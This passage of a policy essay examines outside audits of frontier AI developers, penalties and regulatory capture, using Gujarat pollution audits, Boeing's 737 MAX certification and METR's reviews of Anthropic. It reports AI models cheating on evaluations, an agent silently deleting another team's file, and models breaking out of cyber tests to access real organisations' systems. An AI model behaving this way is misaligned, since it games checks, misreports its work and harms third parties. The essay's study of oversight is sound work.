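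Lawsuits can fill some of the gaps. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Liability helps a person who can point to an injury and its cause, but it helps much less when the harm is spread thinly or has many causes, as with the local newspaper that slowly loses readers to chatbots.

American states may also lose some of their power over everyday harms. Mowshowitz opposes any federal law that would stop states from regulating frontier safety, but is open to one that overrides their rules on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. Uniform rules would be easier for companies to follow, but the people whom the state rules protect would be worse off unless Congress replaced those rules with something at least as good.

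Early drafts of Europe's Code named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The final version removed it from that list and requires a full assessment of four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide whether a threat is serious enough to count. The AI Act, which elected legislators approved, mentions fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but the unelected experts who drafted the Code decided how much work companies must do about threats to those rights.

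## Inspection and audit by outsiders

California requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but it sends nobody to check that they do. Third-party assessment, an examination by someone who is neither the product's maker nor its customer, could provide that check. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, describes the designs under discussion, which range from licensed private certifiers to evaluators who work inside the companies. CDT warns that a badly designed system might miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

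### How an assessment works and how companies can weaken it

If an outsider wants to check a developer's claim that its model won't help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer can weaken every step of the check without lying.

| Step | What a sound assessment needs | How a company can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Someone whose income doesn't depend on the verdict | Hire a lenient firm, and replace it if it becomes strict |
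| Scope | The question the public cares about: can the model help make the weapon? | Ask only whether staff followed the company's own procedures |
| Access | The model with and without its filters, and the company's own test results | Offer only the finished product, as a customer would see it |
| Testing | Enough time, and tests the developer hasn't seen | Allow a few days, or train the model on published tests |
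| Reporting | The assessor's own words, in public | Keep a right to edit, redact or veto the report |
| Consequence | Somebody who has to act on a bad result | Release the model before the assessor finishes |

A narrow scope can make an audit law nearly useless. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT thinks its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered their software. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest had broken the law, because they didn't know which of them used a tool that it covered.

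Outside assessors often get limited access even when both sides cooperate. In September 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR worked unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed these terms, so readers can at least take them into account.

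Better access wouldn't have solved every problem, because METR was running out of hard enough tests. In June it had tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. These results showed the minimum the model could do, but METR could not use them to set an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). To show that a model can't do something more dangerous, an assessor needs harder tasks that it reliably fails.

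Models can also spoil a test by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that assessors often can't predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that there is little agreement among experts about which risks matter most.

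### Who pays: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay an assessor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants and auditors admitted that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800.

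Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. The sample included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them as follows.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
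2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

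Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The table shows how many readings for particulates (the dust and soot from boiler chimneys) fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
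| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 56% in the back-checks, so roughly 29% of readings were false passes. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to 5% or 6% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than merely attracting more honest firms.

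The plants then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had used such penalties on about one plant in ten, disconnecting the plant's water or electricity.

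Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe, and back-checks would achieve little if plants could still pick an auditor known to be lenient. Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules in 2015.

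### What carries over to AI

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat plants' auditors had before the reform. A public authority could instead charge every frontier developer a fee, use the pooled fees to pay assessors, and assign them to companies at random. A second team could repeat some of the tests, such as measuring how long skilled testers take to get past a weapons filter.

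Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. The pollution limit was a number, and competent engineers who sample the same chimney a fortnight apart should get similar readings. But competent assessors can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, so a back-check couldn't distinguish a biased assessor from one with a different opinion. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to draw on, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and a developer may object if the lottery picks one that also works closely with a rival.

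Back-checks, in which inspectors recheck a sample of auditors' reports, are also less effective when each auditor files few reports. If an auditor files ten false reports and inspectors recheck each with a 20% probability, the inspectors have an 89% chance of catching at least one. If an AI assessor with only two clients files two false reports, that chance falls to 36%. To raise it to 89%, inspectors would have to recheck about two-thirds of all reports, which would be excessive for thousands of factories but is feasible for a dozen AI developers.

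The Gujarat plants also responded to honest reports because they expected the regulator to act on those reports. No American agency has that kind of power over frontier AI.

### When the manufacturer's employees inspect for the regulator

A regulator that lacks specialists may ask the manufacturer's own engineers to inspect on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new American aircraft designs, has done this for decades. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

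Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported directly to the agency. A 2005 rule let approved companies select and manage these engineers themselves, and Boeing began doing so in 2009. Boeing paid and promoted the engineers who checked its designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. Eventually about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

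Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus. It wanted the aircraft to fly so much like older 737s that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it. To make the handling similar, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and few pilots knew it existed because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

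Delegation made the danger harder for the FAA to see. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had not always told the agency what they knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several of these FAA representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

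Delegation wasn't the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilots could have tried to deceive government inspectors too. The FAA had also delegated much of its work during a very safe period. Between February 2009 and the Lion Air crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a large American airline.

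Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

- The FAA has to approve each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses to represent it, and must assign its own safety advisers to stay in contact with them.
- Managers who harass or interfere with these employees face civil penalties.
- The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
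- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

The internal monitoring teams that AI companies promised in the White House accord will be in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers, who had formal duties to a regulator. Boeing's record suggests that evaluators inside an AI company need to be employed by an outside organisation and to report directly to public officials. Those officials also need enough expertise to recognise an important change when they hear of one, which the FAA lacked when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

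### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

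This is less reassuring than a simple verdict of "low risk", because each new model weakens the main reason for judging the risk low. METR had already assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1, by the time the review appeared.

Material that Anthropic kept out of the public report changed the reviewers' opinion. Some examples in it led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

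In November METR published a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw far more evidence for this study but could publish much less of it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

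The private evidence mattered here too, because Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out most of its uncertainty. In August the company said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

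Preparing for an outside inspection can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The search found three incidents. In August, staff collecting material to share with METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

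### Testing without inside access

An assessor can learn a good deal without entering the company. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

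The benchmark covers 20 models, with cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. The figures in the table come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except the highest rate, which Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
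| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, so chance could easily explain the gap between OpenAI's two models, but not plausibly the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's three models also differ so much that a developer's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. It also publishes every result, whereas Anthropic could have blocked the publication of METR's October review. The tracker's figures give customers a reason to avoid the worst models and developers a reason to improve them.

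But tests of this kind can't assess a company's internal monitoring, its security against theft or the models that only its own staff use. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks doesn't prove that a model will behave well when the stakes are high or when the situation suggests that nobody is watching. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells security products for AI systems, and it publishes an independence policy to address this.

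### Who is qualified and who is independent

All signatories of the White House accord need auditors, but few people outside the leading companies know how to examine a frontier model. Many of those who do once worked at these companies or have friends there.

In September Amodei promised to admit evaluators such as METR to Anthropic without waiting for a law, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest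 if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

His point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The evidence on METR's closeness to the company is more mixed. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said publicly that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its October review was also unflattering. Friendship could still influence which questions an assessor asks, and readers would have no way to notice a missing question.

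Strict rules on independence would make the shortage of assessors worse. If nobody who had worked at an AI company in the past five years could assess one, the remaining candidates might not know where to look for problems. A better rule might bar people from assessing their former employers or close friends, while allowing them to assess other companies. METR has already worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot study of their internal AI agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

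A public laboratory can avoid depending on the companies' money. The AI Security Institute uses government funds to pay its own specialists, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. In August 2026 it published a report on the troubling behaviour of Mythos 5 in one of its tests. However, it relies on developers for access to models before release, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. It also has no legal power to block a model's release.

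### The Massachusetts proposal and other pending rules

In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would make Massachusetts the first American state to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no provisions on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July. The bill will fail unless both chambers pass an agreed text by 5 January.

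A state AI safety bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese summary of the dispute, says the results would be public and the requirement would cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The state could not use a bad result to halt AI development. Illinois requires a yearly audit that mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines.

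The Massachusetts provision has better scope than the Illinois law because evaluators would judge the danger itself. Its main weakness is that developers would still choose and pay the evaluators, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. A later amendment could have the state assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a common fund.

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes the Massachusetts proposal as an attempt to create the country's strictest state-level safeguards for AI. Anthropic supports the proposal, saying that companies shouldn't grade their own safety. OpenAI prefers yearly audits on the Illinois model and argues that frequent reviews would delay security models that help defenders.

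Oversight should address OpenAI's worry about delay, since attackers won't wait for an evaluation. Evaluators could start while a model is still in training, and the law could let a developer give an urgent security tool to selected defenders first. But yearly audits would be too infrequent for this industry. METR published its assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 12 weeks apart, and at that pace a company would release about four models between audits.

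More frequent evaluations would need more evaluators. Six developers would need about 18 evaluations a year under the Massachusetts schedule. If each took ten specialists two months, 30 specialists could do the work. That is a small number for a public programme to train, but AI companies would try to recruit the same people.

California legislators are considering a bill, the Assure Act, that would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

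### Secrecy and security

Companies have some good reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Anthropic told METR that it made its November redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. If that is right, full publication could intensify the competition that makes careful testing difficult. But a company could give the same explanation for hiding an embarrassing result, and a reader of the redacted report couldn't tell the difference.

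METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses the problem of redactions by letting METR disclose when one affected its conclusions. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers how much they are taking on trust. A regulator with access to the full text could also reject redactions that protect only the company's reputation. Under Europe's Code of Practice, regulators already receive documents that the public may see only in summary.

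Developers also fear that an assessor could leak a model or let spies steal it, but most testing doesn't require handing over a copy. METR tested the Mythos models through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Assessors could do more sensitive work, such as studying a model's internal workings, on the company's premises with its equipment. The company could reasonably check assessors' backgrounds, but it shouldn't have an unlimited right to reject them, or it would regain control over who inspects it.

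The tests themselves can hurt people, because assessors often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default.

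The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records happened in tests built by another outside partner. That partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude online. Any scheme for licensing assessors would need to check both that they can contain a dangerous model and that they are independent of its maker.

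## Penalties, funding and the regulator's independence

An inspector's findings change little unless somebody can act on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution partly because the regulator could disconnect their water or electricity. An AI regulator also needs penalties that companies take seriously. But officials who can stop a product can use that power to help their friends or punish their critics, so the regulator's power needs limits.

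### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than the gain from breaking it. The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The table applies it to a hypothetical AI company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here €600 million) | $1 million per violation |
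| Expected fine if the chance of detection is one in ten | €60 million | $100,000 |
| Expected fine if the chance is one in two | €300 million | $500,000 |

In the earlier example of two competing companies, each gained $300 million by releasing its model without three months of tests. If the law required the tests and the gain were €300 million, Europe's maximum fine would deter a company only if the chance of detection were above 50%. California's maximum fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless the attorney general could prove more than 300 separate violations.

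A company is less likely to be fined than to be caught, because officials must also prove the breach and defend the fine in court. They rarely impose the maximum fine. But a company that breaks the law may also lose customers and face lawsuits, so some companies will obey even when the fine alone is too small to deter them.

Raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two deters as much as raising the maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 15%. Legislators may find it easier to pay for inspectors than to pass such a large fine. Very large fines also do not always worry investors. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, over its handling of personal data. Facebook's shares rose when newspapers reported the expected settlement.

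Smaller fines can still work if companies expect more of them. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

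### Why some regulators can stop a product

A fine can't deter a company from risking more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up worth €2 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing €500 billion of harm. The expected harm is €5 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the €2 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is €20 million. They gain from releasing the model if they expect it to earn more than that. A fine above €2 billion wouldn't change their decision, because the company couldn't pay it. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986 and saw it as a reason to regulate safety in advance.

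Money also can't undo some harms, so medicines regulators decide whether to approve a drug before it goes on sale. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few of them in the United States, because Kelsey had refused to approve it.

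The power to stop a product can also do harm. A regulator that delays a good drug leaves patients untreated, and they may never learn that the delay harmed them. The public is more likely to blame officials for approving a dangerous product than for holding back a useful one, which can make officials too cautious. Delaying an AI model that finds security flaws could similarly leave hospitals exposed to hackers. This is a reason to limit the power to cases of severe harm and to make officials decide quickly.

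### The ladder of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed that regulators should normally begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. The later steps are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. Most cases should end in the early steps, which saves money and keeps the goodwill of companies that made an honest mistake.

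Requests and mild penalties work because more severe penalties can follow. Suppose officials find a flaw in a model's weapons filter and ask the company to fix it, which would cost €40 million. If the company refuses, there is a 50% chance that officials will take the model off the market for a month, which would cost the company €400 million. Refusing has an expected cost of €200 million, so the company fixes the filter and the model stays on the market. If the maximum penalty were a €1 million fine, a company that cared only about profit would ignore the request. Similarly, the nuclear industry's own criticism of the Peach Bottom plant achieved little until the regulator had closed the plant.

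A regulator also needs penalties between sending a letter and closing a company. With only those two options, it will hardly ever close a company over a moderate breach, and the company knows this. Europe's AI Act provides more such penalties than SB 53.

| Step | European Commission under the AI Act | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Talks and requests for information | Informal contact |
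| Order to fix a problem | Yes | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | No |

Ayres and Braithwaite treated starting at the bottom of the ladder as the default. This suits small breaches by companies that the regulator will deal with again, but it would be reckless if a company were about to release a model that could help people make a nerve agent. Moving up the ladder can also take longer than a frontier model stays on the market.

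### Europe's first enforcement test

The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 but has not yet fined anyone under them. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

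The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research activities, because both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but that legal experts have doubted this. If the experts are right, companies can't be fined for such incidents, however high the maximum fine, unless legislators extend the Act's duties to cover testing.

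A case can also take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. At the current pace of AI development, a company would have replaced the model under investigation several times before such a case ended.

### How companies can capture a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Mancur Olson had already explained why the public resists so weakly. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $5 each. The rule is worthwhile, because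 its total benefit of $1.5 billion exceeds its total cost of $1 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while a person who stands to gain $5 has little reason to take even a day to defend it.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. The regulator may depend on them for information, hire their former staff and come to share their view of what is reasonable. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews record informed opinions and don't measure how much policy changed.

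AI companies and their backers spend money on both lobbying and elections. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, a much larger company with many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million in 2024. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

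Such spending is legal, and companies have taken both sides. The spending alone doesn't prove that it changed a law, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them. But legislators who watched the campaign against Bores could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law would now draw well-funded opposition.

Personal access can matter more than money. In May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order on reviewing frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had recently been Trump's AI adviser, telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly raised the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. The Washington Times (2026) reported that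 others also attributed the opposition to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that OpenAI supported the order. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

### Staff and pay

A regulator that can't hire specialists has to rely on the companies' account of their own products. In 2024 Congress let the Commerce Department spend up to $10 million on its AI testing centre. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay above the usual scale and could let an AI regulator do the same.

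The workload is already considerable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at any time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review. If each review occupied ten specialists throughout, the longer period would require 60 specialists and the shorter one 20. There was therefore a practical argument for the short review the companies preferred, although a shorter review may miss more.

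Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But officials may also be strict to show off their skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending the SEC's targets had mostly enforced the law more aggressively. AI testing is more like patent examination, because an official would repeatedly judge products from a few likely employers.

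### The executive order of June 2026

A regulator can also serve the politicians above it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed in June, sets up a voluntary review of models that might be good at hacking:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified set of tests. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
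2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and leaves the departments' existing legal powers unchanged.

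One of those powers proved more important than the voluntary review. Within two weeks of the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Fortune (2026) describes this as a use of export controls that effectively removed the models from the market. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on Fable 5 "chaotic". On 26 June, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

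Congress has given no agency specific power to license AI models, but the government had found another way to stop one. On Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement ladder, the government had persuasion at the bottom, a ban at the top and little in between. OpenAI's cooperation fits their theory, since a company is more likely to agree to a request two weeks after the government has taken a rival's product off the market.

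The government did not publish the rules for its decisions. It finalised the review framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October and did not know which models it covered. The campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages through a public-records lawsuit, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had asked the White House about reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings.

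Critics say the system is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Americans for Responsible Innovation asserts in its legislative blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but two people said that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models.

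The government had a serious reason to act, because Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. Classified tests are defensible, since a published test could show attackers what to try. But without published criteria or reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government restricted Anthropic's models because they were dangerous or because officials disliked the company. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon, and some of Trump's allies blamed it for the extra scrutiny.

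Secrecy can also favour large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A company that knows the rules can design its model to pass, while a newcomer has to guess. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that selecting trusted partners would let officials favour some companies over others, although they thought the draft order was worth that risk. They also warned that cancelling it would leave the government dealing with companies privately, on terms that changed from case to case. They wanted Congress to set stable rules.

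European regulators can also come under political pressure. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which negotiates trade with Washington. Weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's digital laws, from entering the United States. That could make future commissioners more reluctant to fine American companies.

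### Presidents can now dismiss most regulators

Congress had tried to protect some American regulators since 1914, when it created the FTC, by forbidding presidents to dismiss them without a good reason. FTC members served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

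On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it so that they answer to the president and the president answers to the voters. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, so its members exercise executive power.

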